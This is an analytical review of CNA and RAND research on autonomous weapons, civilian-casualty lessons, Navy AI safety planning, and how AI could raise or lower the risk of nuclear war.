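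Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent loss of effectiveness and no increase in casualties among the troops. Lewis thinks the main reason is that some decisions were made in advance, in calmer conditions, which left soldiers fewer to make under pressure. This is plausible, but McChrystal changed many things at once, including which kinds of military action he allowed, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Lewis also relies heavily on earlier studies that he wrote or co-wrote, so the 2018 paper is less of an independent check than its many footnotes make it appear.

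### A strike in Uruzgan

An incident in CNA's paper shows that many people can contribute to a single mistake. Early on 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team landed in western Uruzgan, Afghanistan, with Afghan soldiers and police. While waiting for daylight, the team received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. A Predator drone crew saw two SUVs driving toward the team and assumed they were hostile.

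The Predator crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, were joined by a third, and ended up about 12 kilometers from the American team. Imagery analysts studying the same video at another site generally described the people as less threatening than the crew did, and reported that children were present. But the analysts could reach the ground team only through the crew, and the team never learned about the children.

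Helicopters then attacked the vehicles with missiles and fired rockets at individuals. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in brightly colored clothes of a kind that Afghan women wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

Lewis's approach is to look for every point at which somebody could have prevented the strike. Before the mission, commanders could have given the analysts a direct line to the ground team. The Predator crew could have passed on the report of children. The team could have waited, since the vehicles had moved well away, and Lewis lists this kind of "tactical patience" among the best practices for protecting civilians. (He works through the Patriot shootdown of the Navy jet in the same way, and traces it back as far as a planning decision not to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.)

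If the Army had sent an autonomous weapon and required a person to approve its target, the first missile would probably still have been fired, because that person would have had the same bad information as the people who approved the real attack. After the first missile in the real attack, the pilots noticed something nobody had told them to look for and broke off. An autonomous weapon might have kept firing unless its designers had thought of this case. Uruzgan therefore supports Lewis on how to prevent the first mistake and Scharre on how to limit the damage afterwards.

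### Control over the whole targeting process

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that understanding human control should start from how armed forces actually choose their targets. Lewis built on her idea in his August 2018 paper for CNA, where he divides control over force among those who run operations, those who build and train the military, and those who make law and policy. Lawyers review a weapon, engineers test it and instructors train its operators. A commander sets the rules for using force, and planners decide where the weapon goes. By the time an operator decides whether to fire, other people have settled much of what the operator will see and how much time there will be to think. Analysts study the results so that everyone involved can adjust.

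Lewis's best evidence that the process matters more than the weapon is his comparison of armed drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, where drones had ten times the rate of incidents with civilian casualties. There was good reason to expect few mistakes from drones, which have sharp cameras and small weapons, and supporters called their strikes surgical. Lewis blames a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and he thinks the drone's reputation for precision made people careless about procedure. CNA notes that the finding applies only to that period and place. If drones also flew harder missions, that would explain part of the gap.

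This view also covers software that does not fire weapons, such as that used in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out people, buildings and vehicles in drone video. Lewis pointed out in August 2018 that such software was already in operational use, though diplomats paid more attention to autonomous weapons. He feared that AI could make targeting harder to question. In what officials called "signature strikes" in Pakistan, American drones attacked unidentified people whose behavior fit the signs of militancy, and some of the dead were hostages. A program that finds such signs in huge amounts of data but cannot explain its choices could make similar mistakes harder to catch.

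The same kind of software could also save lives. In 2017, coalition aircraft bombed a bridge over the Euphrates without hurting any civilians, but the strike cut off Raqqa's water supply because the bridge carried a main water pipe. CNA suggests in its release that machine learning could help planners foresee such consequences.

### The disagreement over a ban

Lewis recommended that the United Nations talks shift their focus from human control to reducing unintended engagements. He compared autonomous weapons to early self-driving cars, which a 2015 study found were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash. The self-driving cars were never at fault, because they obeyed the rules, but they could not anticipate other people's bad driving. Similarly, a weapon could comply with the laws of war and still kill civilians whom a more cautious one would spare. Lewis proposed a "crawl-walk-run"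 approach, in which armed forces would first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to recognize, such as underwater, and move to harder settings only as they learned. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* also argues that declining to explore such weapons would put American military dominance at risk.

Many supporters of a ban want a person to make the final decision in each attack. Lewis has good evidence that this isn't enough, but that evidence doesn't show it is unnecessary. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants human control during a weapon's development, activation and operation. CNA reports that the Committee still thinks a person will probably need to pull the trigger or be able to cancel the attack. Somebody with this view could adopt all of Lewis's measures and also keep a person at the trigger.

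At times Lewis seems to want broader human involvement to replace the human decision on the final engagement. *The human-machine relationship*, Digital Watch's account of a panel on which he spoke, summarizes him as suggesting that this may be better. The casualty records offer little support for this stronger claim, because they contain hardly any cases in which a machine attacked without a human decision.

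Philosophers such as Robert Sparrow argue that if a machine chooses to do something that would be a war crime for a soldier, there may be nobody whom a court can fairly punish. Lewis replies that the chain of command stays responsible, as it does for a cruise missile. Investigators would look into any malfunction and hold the decision-maker responsible "if the fault could have been anticipated". But learning systems are worrying largely because their faults are hard to anticipate. A commander who relied on test results in good faith might escape blame under Lewis's rule, which would leave the gap in responsibility that Sparrow describes.

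Human Rights Watch also appeals to the Martens Clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, which protects people in cases no treaty covers by invoking humanity and "the public conscience". It cites a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 percent opposed them. CNA answers that polls are a poor source of law because opinions of new technology change, as they did with telephones and computers, and that several governments do not accept the clause as a separate source of law. This is a fair reply to the legal argument, but it does less to answer the people in the survey, some of whom may think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone even if it makes fewer mistakes.

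Sparrow asks that a machine make no mistakes, because soldiers are not supposed to target civilians. Lewis prefers a standard from two other philosophers, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, that a machine must pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. He suggests that if an armed force could show that a machine met this standard, the law might oblige the force to use it.

The two sides also view the pace of technology differently. According to CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), supporters of a ban want governments to agree before it is too late, while opponents expect that machines might someday outperform people in war. Lewis's gradual approach depends on armed forces' willingness to stop if the early lessons are bad. Anyone who doubts that they would stop while rivals build the same weapons has a reason to want the ban first.

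### The 2019 plan for the Navy

The Chief of Naval Operations had ordered a framework for how the Navy should use AI, and Lewis and Vavrichek (2019) supplied a draft in August 2019, *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*. It covered autonomous systems, decision support systems, and software for tasks such as predicting when equipment will need repair. A month later Lewis finished *AI Safety*, an action plan that deals with what could go wrong.

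Lewis separates risks that can affect any use of AI (bias, unpredictable or unexplainable behavior, and tampering) from those that come with particular naval uses. A decision support system can overload its users or lead them to trust it too much or too little, and an autonomous system can kill the wrong people or do something that a rival mistakes for an attack. Lewis does not say which risk is the most serious. His method, which comes from an international standard on risk management, includes a step for judging severity, but he leaves most of that work to the Navy.

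| What the plan recommends | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Convene a board to question assumptions about future war and propose ways of using AI | Navy leadership |
| Hold regular experiments with autonomous systems and human-machine teams | The Navy; single commands could start on their own |
| Use the results to revise how forces would operate | The Navy |
| Measure performance in detail, including how much trust each system deserves | The Navy; commands could bring in outside assessors |
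| Study bias, unpredictability and tampering | The Navy, with universities and industry |
| Put somebody in charge and manage the risks of each use | The Navy, which would choose the person or office |

The Marine Corps set a precedent for the board in 1956, when it convened one to rethink its organization for the atomic age. The experiments can begin before the technology is finished, since the Marines worked out tactics for helicopter landings before the squadron involved had any helicopters. Industry has a part because it has most of the expertise. In 2018 the five largest American technology companies spent 15 times as much on research and development as the federal government spent on information technology research.

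The recommendations have no deadlines or budgets, and apart from the board they are mostly addressed to the Navy as a whole. Lewis expects some officers to object that safety will slow them down. He answers with the example of special operations forces in Afghanistan, who re-examined their targeting because of civilian casualties and found weaknesses that were also causing missions to fail. After they fixed these, they harmed civilians less often and succeeded more often.

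The most practical part of the plan lists nine ways to make an autonomous weapon less likely to attack the wrong target. Several fit Lewis's example of unmanned boats guarding a port. Commanders could place the sensors and weapons to leave time for a warning. Engineers could give the boats a way to disable an approaching ship before using lethal force. Operators could track friendly and civilian vessels from the start, without waiting for one to look threatening, and adjust the system's autonomy as the danger changes. If an enemy jams the link, a boat could return to a set place, which resembles Scharre's "fail-safe" option.

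One of the nine is an advantage that unmanned vehicles have over soldiers. The troops in Kunar fired because they thought they were about to come under attack. An unmanned vehicle can move closer and look again, because if it is wrong about the threat, the Navy loses a machine rather than a person.

The plan is weaker on risks that the casualty records don't cover. It gives escalation one short paragraph among the risks of autonomy, and all nine measures are meant to prevent unintended engagements, although warnings and human supervision might also help to avoid a war. Lewis had hundreds of mistaken attacks to study but no comparable records of autonomous systems starting international crises. His one detailed example of a technical risk is racial bias in policing software, which he chose because bias was the greatest international concern at that year's United Nations talks. He mostly refers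 the Navy to research elsewhere on unpredictable behavior.

### Turning principles into questions

A different CNA team wrote the 2021 study and used a different kind of evidence. The Defense Department had adopted ethical principles for AI, including that it should be "traceable" and "governable", but engineers can't test a weapon against such general terms. Stumborg and colleagues set out to write questions whose answers could be checked.

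CNA's researchers read almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, national AI strategies, research on facial recognition and loan decisions, and papers by groups that wanted a ban. They took 4,641 concerns from these documents, then removed duplicates and any concern that autonomy had not created, that was neither legal nor ethical, or that could not be measured or tested. This left 565 questions in 13 groups, although a form at the front of the study gives 559 questions. The groups cover topics such as legal accountability, testing, training, records of what a system did, and teamwork between people and machines.

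The questions include whether a system can recognize that somebody is surrendering, whether it can detect its own unintended behavior and shut itself down, and whether the original risk assessment still applies if a mission lasts longer or covers more ground than planned. An engineer can turn a question into a contract term by changing "can the system" to "the system shall". A commander can use the relevant questions as a checklist before an operation.

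The team did not rank the questions, arguing that their importance depends on the mission and that the number of documents mentioning a concern is a bad guide to how much it matters. Surrender, for example, appeared in only two documents. Experts in the Defense Department objected to some questions for contradicting their organizations' positions, but the team kept the questions because it had no authority to settle such disputes. It recommended that the department maintain an official version of the list, publish as much of it as possible, and require autonomous systems to have features that allow ethical use.

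This work is useful, partly because it makes it harder for a contractor or an officer to say that nobody thought of a problem. Most of the questions, however, call for a yes or a no, which is a poor way to assess brittle systems. A drone might recognize a surrender in every trial, so that its tester could honestly answer "yes", and still miss one at dusk or one by a man with an injured arm. One of the 13 groups of questions deals with whether the tests were broad enough, but that is the hardest question on the list and can't easily be reduced to a yes or a no.

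### Can past operations predict how learning systems fail?

The records are probably a good guide to how people will use new machines. In the friendly-fire cases, the necessary information often existed but did not reach the shooter, and an AI system will depend on the same chains of command and radio links. Excessive trust is also likely to recur. Lewis describes an experiment at the Georgia Tech Research Institute in which a robot labeled as an emergency guide led 40 people the wrong way, went in circles or broke down. By his account, all of them still followed it when an emergency seemed to begin.

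The files from Afghanistan are a much poorer guide to the machine's own errors. They show where tired or frightened people go wrong, but a machine might do well in those situations and fail in ones that no soldier found difficult. For example, tiny changes to an image, sometimes invisible to a person, can make a program mistake one object for another, which Lewis admits surprised even the best experts.

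The setting may change too. Most of the civilian-casualty cases come from wars against insurgents who could not jam American communications on a large scale. CNA observes that misunderstandings between units are common but usually do no harm, because people keep talking and eventually notice them. An autonomous system that is out of contact loses this protection. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (2021), by researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, raises the related problem that risk analysts normally assume the likelihood of an accident stays constant, which does not match naval operations.

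Lewis expects AI to cause problems that nobody has foreseen, and he wants analysts to study its use continually, as they did in Afghanistan, where the high rate of drone incidents was a surprise. Experiments could reveal some of these problems before anybody dies. The armed forces would have to learn about the rest from real mistakes, and might need many of them. Suppose that human crews harm civilians in one strike out of 100 and a new machine does so in one out of 200. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), analysts would need about 4,700 strikes of each kind to be reasonably confident that the machine was safer. By then the machine would have harmed civilians in about 23 strikes. If engineers retrained it along the way, its error rate might have changed, and the analysts would have to start counting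 again.

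## The 2018 RAND paper on AI and nuclear war

Lewis could learn from hundreds of mistaken attacks, but there has never been a nuclear exchange to learn from. Geist and Lohn, a historian of Russia and an engineer, instead gathered experts in 2017 and asked them how AI might raise or lower the risk of nuclear war by 2040. AI could make such a war more likely without ever controlling a nuclear weapon, as Lohn and Geist (2018) told general readers in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*

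### Three workshops

| Workshop | Participants | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica, 1 May 2017 | 16, many of them RAND researchers on nuclear weapons or AI | Which uses of AI would interest nuclear powers in four imagined conflicts? |
| San Francisco, 25 May 2017 | 19: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both and four from neither | Could AI find an enemy's nuclear forces? Should it advise leaders in a crisis? What could AI policy learn from nuclear arms control? |
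| Arlington, 9 June 2017 | 15: eight who worked on nuclear issues, five on AI (mostly AI policy) and two on how the military buys weapons | How could a country protect its forces from AI tracking? Should the United States change its plans for new nuclear weapons? Could AI help arms control, or be subject to it? |

The Santa Monica group worked from political scenarios because Geist and Lohn thought world politics would be easier to predict than AI. In one scenario, Russia gained a large lead in long-range nuclear weapons after the collapse of New START, the treaty that limited Russian and American arsenals. In another, China caught up with both countries. In a third, Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. In the last, a collapsing North Korean government lashed out at its neighbors. The first two look less remote now. New START has expired, and China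 is on course to go from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

The San Francisco participants split into groups, which disagreed about whether AI could find an enemy's nuclear forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear experts thought it could. Another group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes that fool another. That group expected states to use similar tricks to hide their missiles. The group with more nuclear expertise seems to have trusted AI more than the group with the AI expert did.

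The defense officials and people from the State Department attended the Arlington workshop. Participants there suggested attacking the sensors and communications that feed a tracking system rather than the AI itself. They saw many weaknesses in the American plans for new nuclear weapons but no obviously better alternative. Most doubted that governments could restrict AI as they restrict nuclear weapons, and some thought doing so would require measures as extreme as interning AI researchers. A few AI researchers in San Francisco had been more hopeful about restricting AI, because only a limited number of factories make the necessary chips.

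### Three kinds of strategic stability

Strategic stability exists when nuclear rivals have no significant incentive to act provocatively. Geist and Lohn distinguish three forms of it, which differ mainly in timescale.

First-strike stability means no country can launch a surprise attack on another without fearing a devastating response. It depends on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Crisis stability means leaders already in a confrontation, as they were over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, can get through it without starting or escalating a fight. Arms race stability means neither side has a military advantage it could exploit, so neither has to hurry to build more weapons.

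A country can improve one kind of stability while damaging another. Promising an enormous, automatic retaliation deters surprise attacks. But in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and warning systems may misread the situation, that promise is dangerous because a false alarm could trigger the retaliation.

The Soviet Union faced this choice late in the Cold War. It reportedly considered a "Dead Hand" that would launch the surviving missiles by itself if it lost contact with the country's leaders, but preferred a system called Perimeter that kept people involved. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how Perimeter supposedly worked. Officers would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the General Staff, it would give duty officers in a bunker the authority to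 launch. Accounts differ on the details, and some former officials deny that it ever entered service.

Former officers explained that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. That purpose fits the Soviets' decision to keep the system secret, which would make no sense if they had built it to frighten the Americans. On that account, Perimeter helped crisis stability, at least as long as its sensors worked. The effect of automation on a crisis therefore depends on which decisions it takes over and what the leaders would have done without it.

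Alliances also complicate deterrence. The British defence minister Denis Healey observed that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but the Europeans needed 95 percent to feel safe. The United States built a huge arsenal partly to satisfy its allies, and its size made Soviet leaders suspect that the Americans wanted to be able to strike first.

AI could upset these arrangements well before it made a nuclear war winnable. The United States would like to track the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power. Russia and China fear that the same technology would eventually work against them, whatever the Americans intend.

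### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn considered futures in which AI stalls or becomes superintelligent, but concentrated on those in between, where AI becomes much more capable and still makes mistakes. They sorted opinions about these intermediate futures into three camps.

"Complacents" expected AI to change little, because the problems of nuclear war were too hard for it. They thought a program would have too little data and could not reliably distinguish real missiles from decoys. Judging whether an enemy meant to escalate would require so much general knowledge that a machine better at it than people would already be better than people at nearly everything.

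"Alarmists" thought that AI would endanger existing nuclear forces or otherwise upset the balance, and some would not trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. A few had worked on earlier programs of this kind and remembered how poorly those programs performed. Alarmists also argued that a tracking system could cause trouble merely because a rival believed it worked.

"Subversionists" cared most about how easily an enemy could trick AI. Such tricks can make war less likely or more likely. A country that knows how to fool its enemy's tracking software can stop worrying that its missiles will be found. But a country that thinks it can fool its enemy's early-warning software might decide that a surprise attack would work.

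The camps overlap more than the labels suggest. Complacents mostly make a claim about what AI can do, whereas the Alarmists' point about belief would hold even if the Complacents were right about the technology. The paper doesn't count the members of each camp, and it acknowledges that the AI engineers who took part were probably more interested in AI safety than is typical, so it may underrepresent the Complacents. The name "Complacents" also casts their view unfavorably. The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, so outsiders can't judge which opinions came from people who knew the subject well.

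### Tracking mobile missile launchers

Missiles in fixed silos have become vulnerable because an enemy knows where they are and can hit them accurately. Russia and China therefore also put missiles on mobile launchers. To destroy these, an attacker has to know where each one is or bombard the whole area where it might be.

American interest in using AI to target mobile missiles predates machine learning's recent successes. In the late 1980s, a research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles, but the computers of the time weren't good enough. Geist and Lohn thought that improvements in image recognition and in combining data from many sensors might make this possible.

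Even after an attacker finds the launcher, it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. RAND's computer model accounted for sensors, image processing, weapon speed and the size of each explosion. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the attacker needs three W88 warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one launcher. Each W88 has a yield of 475 kilotons, roughly 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. With the 100-kiloton W76, the attacker needs five. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if launched from close by, and even conventional explosives might work if launched from only a few minutes' flight away.

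A simple calculation, which is not RAND's, shows why delay matters so much. Suppose a launcher can drive in any direction at speed *v*, and that *t* is the time since the attacker last saw it. It could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*. If one weapon destroys every launcher within a distance *R*, the attacker needs at least

$$N = \left(\frac{vt}{R}\right)^2$$

weapons, rounded up. Because the time is squared, doubling the delay quadruples the area to be covered. For a launcher that drives at 30 kilometers an hour and a weapon that destroys it within 3 kilometers, the numbers are:

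| Minutes since the last sighting | Area where the launcher could be | Minimum number of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 square kilometers | 1 |
| 10 | 79 square kilometers | 3 |
| 20 | 314 square kilometers | 12 |
| 30 | 707 square kilometers | 25 |

Real attackers would need more weapons than this, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. But a launcher confined to one road is much easier to hit, since the stretch of road where it might be grows only in proportion to the elapsed time.

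The delay starts from the last sighting, so an attacker could shorten it by sending a missile new information in flight. Otherwise the weapons have to be close, and AI can't change that. A country would notice if a rival moved missiles, ships or aircraft up to its borders, and might conclude it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them. The attacker would be under pressure too, because the chance to strike might last only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons a set distance from each other's launchers. This is one of their better ideas, because inspectors can look for missiles and launch platforms much more easily than they can inspect a secret program.

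Two other RAND researchers, Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, developed the model, which RAND has not published. The paper includes a chart and a few results but doesn't say how fast the launcher moves or what counts as a "high assurance" of destroying it, so an outsider can't tell whether the number of W88s should be three or six. The general conclusion is more reliable because it follows from geometry. Geist later published an appendix on the mathematics of tracking in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

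### Destroying a whole nuclear force

An attacker who could destroy one launcher would still be far from safe, because a single surviving missile could wipe out a city. In another invented example, the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. On average, five launchers will survive, and if the chances are independent, the attacker has less than a 1 percent chance of destroying them all. With a 99 percent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all rises to 37 percent. With 99.9 percent, it rises to 90 percent, and few leaders would risk their country even at those odds.

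The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. They argued that mobile missiles could be tracked partly by satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping between passes. Horowitz and colleagues reply that this assumes the sensors work and the enemy doesn't interfere with them, which might be true in a surprise attack but not after weeks of conventional fighting. The launcher in the table could move anywhere within an area of about 450 square kilometers between satellite passes, so tracking it depends heavily on the aircraft.

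Submarines are harder still to find, even with the swarms of cheap underwater drones that some analysts feared would make the ocean "transparent". Cheap drones are small, so their sensors have a short range and their batteries soon run down. Radio works badly under water, so the drones would have difficulty transmitting their findings to one another or to anybody else. They would also have to identify a detected object as a missile submarine and follow it, perhaps for hours, until a weapon arrived. The attacker would have to do this for every enemy submarine at nearly the same time, or the rest would take precautions.

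AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the danger more seriously, but it lists daunting tasks for an attacker, who must find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers and also stop the victim from firing as soon as its sensors detect the attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) restates the Alarmist view, arguing that AI could make submarines and missiles much easier to locate and that nuclear powers would respond by moving toward hair-trigger alert.

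Geist has become more doubtful that AI will expose nuclear forces. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, explains the argument of Geist's 2023 book in a review that shares its title, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025). Some of the data used to find those forces will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies lie, and collecting more doesn't reveal which parts to ignore. Each new piece of data also has to be fitted together with all the others, and the computing this takes can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

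If two satellite pictures each show 20 identical trucks, there are more than two billion billion ways to match the trucks between them (this example is not in Lin's review). Programmers have a fast method for two pictures, but nobody has found one that is sure to be fast for three or more. Lin points out that the mathematical result concerns the worst case, and that a program might get close enough to the right answer in the cases that actually come up. The theory therefore shows that nobody can guarantee perfect knowledge of a battlefield, but not that a good guess will always fail.

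The stronger argument is that the defender will find ways to counter detection. When radar made bombers visible, air forces learned to fly low and jam the radar. The owner of a missile force knows its weak points better than an enemy does and can test decoys against simulated attacks. AI may help more with hiding missiles than with finding them. Karadeniz (2025), in another review called *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, singles out the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines" as one of its most inventive. This idea is close to what the AI expert's group told RAND in San Francisco.

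### A system that nearly works

These doubts about the technology don't refute the 2018 paper's main claim. Geist and Lohn already accepted that tracking every launcher would be extremely hard and that AI might still fail at it in 2040. They thought such a system might be most dangerous when it worked well enough to worry people but not well enough to settle whether it could find every launcher.

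The paper's best evidence is Russia's Sarmat, a large silo-based missile. Around 2000, Moscow thought mobile missiles would keep its nuclear forces safe and planned to scrap the big silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russian leaders then seem to have lost confidence in the mobile missiles because the United States might be able to track and attack them, a worry that didn't depend on the Americans having a working tracking system. The Sarmat probably can't survive an attack in its silo without a special defense system, so Russia would be tempted to fire it while the enemy's warheads were still on their way. A leader who plans to do this has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

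Horowitz and colleagues are much more skeptical about tracking, but they agree that a country that wrongly believed AI threatened its nuclear forces might put them on higher alert or let lower-ranking officers launch them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reached a similar view after a two-year project with workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) write that a rival's investment in AI could cause alarm even if the system was unfinished and had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

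It's plausible, then, that a belief about AI could be enough to cause trouble. Geist and Lohn go further and say that a nearly effective system "might be even more dangerous than one that already works". They offer little argument for this. The owner of an uncertain system could be tempted into an attack that fails, and a frightened rival could fire first. But a system that plainly worked would give its owner a chance to disarm the rival, who would then have at least as good a reason to fire first. Perhaps the rival would give in instead, or would already have replaced its vulnerable missiles. Geist and Lohn don't work through these possibilities, so their comparison remains a guess.

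It is also hard to say how much of the fear is due to AI. Soviet leaders worried about American missile defenses in the 1980s, though those defenses never worked as advertised, and Russia still worries about them. Russian planners who expect the worst of American technology would probably have found something to fear even without the advances in machine learning.

### An AI adviser in a crisis

The paper's second case is a decision support system, which advises leaders but doesn't act by itself. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 a program might outplay people in parts of military wargames. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, and the company was working on a program to play StarCraft, a computer game with armies and supplies. Leaders who had seen a program win wargames might come to trust it at least as much as their human advisers.

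Some participants thought people would never let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. The second group seemed to be younger, and Geist and Lohn expected it to be in charge by 2040. They worried that people who had relied on software for directions and e-mail would trust it with decisions for which it was unproven.

A program has no real examples from which to learn to recognize that a country is about to start a nuclear war. Developers would have to use simulations and exercises, which contain their designers' assumptions about how an enemy behaves. Human advisers have no experience of nuclear war either, as Geist and Lohn point out, but they can draw on what they know about a foreign leader or about politics in general. A program might treat an unusual situation as a familiar one and give no indication of the error.

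An enemy would also be trying to mislead it, and could do so in several ways. Hackers could change the program, the data going into it or the advice shown on the screen. An enemy could poison the training data, either by getting access to it or by behaving in a misleading way for years. If it held large exercises every autumn and never attacked, for example, a program might learn that large exercises are harmless. (That example is invented, but the paper mentions the method.)

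An enemy could also wait until the program was in use and then feed it inputs chosen to mislead it. With pictures, an attacker can make the kind of tiny change that Lewis described so that the program gives whatever answer the attacker wants. For a program that follows a crisis, the equivalent might be a particular pattern of troop movements and public statements. The attacker doesn't always need access to the program, because inputs that fool one system often fool another. But arranging troop movements is much harder than changing a few pixels, and nobody has shown that such a trick would work on a system that uses many kinds of intelligence.

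The most dangerous result might be an enemy that wrongly believes it can fool the software. Geist and Lohn imagine a country that thinks it has found a pattern of missile launches that the other side's software will classify as safe. It might then attack and find out too late that it was wrong. Testers should try to fool the software before anyone relies on it, but they can only try the tricks they think of.

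The closest historical case is VRYAN, a computer program the KGB developed during the Cold War to compare Soviet and American power. It was supposed to warn leaders when they would have to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to send in reports that fitted what Soviet leaders already believed, which was that the United States wanted to be able to win a nuclear war. The program's results then confirmed the leaders' fears without any enemy interference. During Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that practiced for nuclear war, Moscow allegedly put some of its forces on higher readiness because it thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

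VRYAN was far simpler than anything RAND's experts had in mind, and Soviet leaders were afraid before it produced any results, so it is unclear how much difference it made. Guarding against hackers would not have helped, because its bad data came from the Soviet government itself. This suggests that an AI adviser's most likely source of bad data is the government that owns it.

The danger with tracking is that a rival will overestimate the system, whereas with an adviser the danger is that its owner will. Good results in peacetime could add to the owner's overconfidence. If a warning program went 20 years without a false alarm, its users would naturally come to trust it, even though that record wouldn't show whether it could recognize an attack. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software should report what its sensors measured and leave the interpretation to people. In the Petrov incident,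 the Soviet satellite system reported a "missile strike" when it had detected a flash. A plainer message makes users think about what the data mean, but that takes time, and they may have only minutes in a nuclear crisis.

Countries may also want different things from such a program. Americans tend to worry more about false alarms. Chinese officials fear that their warning systems will miss a real attack, according to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite. If each country adjusts its software to avoid the mistake it fears most, the Chinese system will raise more false alarms. This can be reasonable for a country whose small arsenal might not survive a surprise attack, but it would make the rest of the world less safe.

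### How AI could lower the risk

The most straightforward benefit is better early warning. Leaders with more reliable information about whether an attack was under way would be less likely to answer a false alarm with a real strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that AI might also help them notice a real attack that older systems would miss, which would make it harder for a first strike to succeed. Geist and Lohn warn that an aggressive country might take more risks if it thought it could predict exactly how a rival would react.

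AI could also improve intelligence more generally. If countries could see each other's preparations, secret attacks would be harder to plan. Allies who could see for themselves that no attack was coming might be content with a smaller American arsenal, which would frighten Russia and China less. Geist and Lohn admit that this would take a lot of luck. All sides would need equally good intelligence, they would have to be right to trust it, and none of them could be planning an attack.

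The paper's boldest suggestion is to give a rival a copy of the program that advises on escalation. The rival could then see which moves would lead the program to recommend a stronger response and avoid making them by mistake. But it could also deliberately go up to that limit, or study the program for weaknesses. The paper argues that a well-designed system should stay secure even if an enemy obtains it, a principle cryptographers have used to design codes since the nineteenth century.

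This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which predicts that attacks on machine learning will remain effective for a long time and says that no tester can think of all of them. A cipher that an enemy has studied for years can still be safe because its security depends on a secret key, but machine learning programs have no equivalent. The rival would also have to believe that the copy was the same program the other side used, and that leaders would follow its advice in a crisis. Sharing might be more useful for a simple program with a few clear rules, but a written statement of those rules would be nearly as useful.

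Participants agreed that the most dangerous time would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. If this period fell in peacetime, engineers could keep improving a system until it made fewer mistakes than people. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes a similar argument about trust, which should match a technology's performance. Early on, people expect too much of a technology and don't look for its errors. Later, it may work better than they think, and they use it too little.

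The countries with the most reason to wait before using AI may be the least willing to. Horowitz expects a country that is confident in its second-strike forces to be careful with AI because it has little to gain from a risky system. A country that fears losing its forces has more reason to use such a system early. He and his co-authors had made much the same argument in 2019. If they're right, America's ability to threaten other countries' missiles affects how carefully those countries use AI, and a technical standard for safe software would not remove their reason for taking risks.

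### How likely is it?

Geist and Lohn report that their participants saw "significant potential" for AI to undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040, but they give no probabilities and acknowledge that nobody can predict which of their scenarios will happen. Any number would have been hard to defend. Without probabilities, though, a reader cannot tell whether AI would add a tenth to the risk of nuclear war or double it, or whether a government should worry more about AI tracking missile launchers or AI giving bad advice.

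SIPRI's researchers were somewhat less alarmed. They expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly, and found it hard to imagine AI alone causing a country to use nuclear weapons. Political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. Boulanin and colleagues also pointed out that the effect depends on who gets the technology. If a dominant country uses AI to strengthen its nuclear forces, a weaker rival may no longer be able to deter it, but both sides may be safer if the weaker country uses AI to protect its own forces.

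SIPRI recommended that governments and others learn what AI can realistically do in this field, be more open with one another about their plans, work together on the problems (including on ways to use AI for arms control), and agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces. Only the last would be difficult without trust, and it is also the only one that would constrain anyone. Five years later, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) still found that the lack of a shared understanding was holding back common standards.

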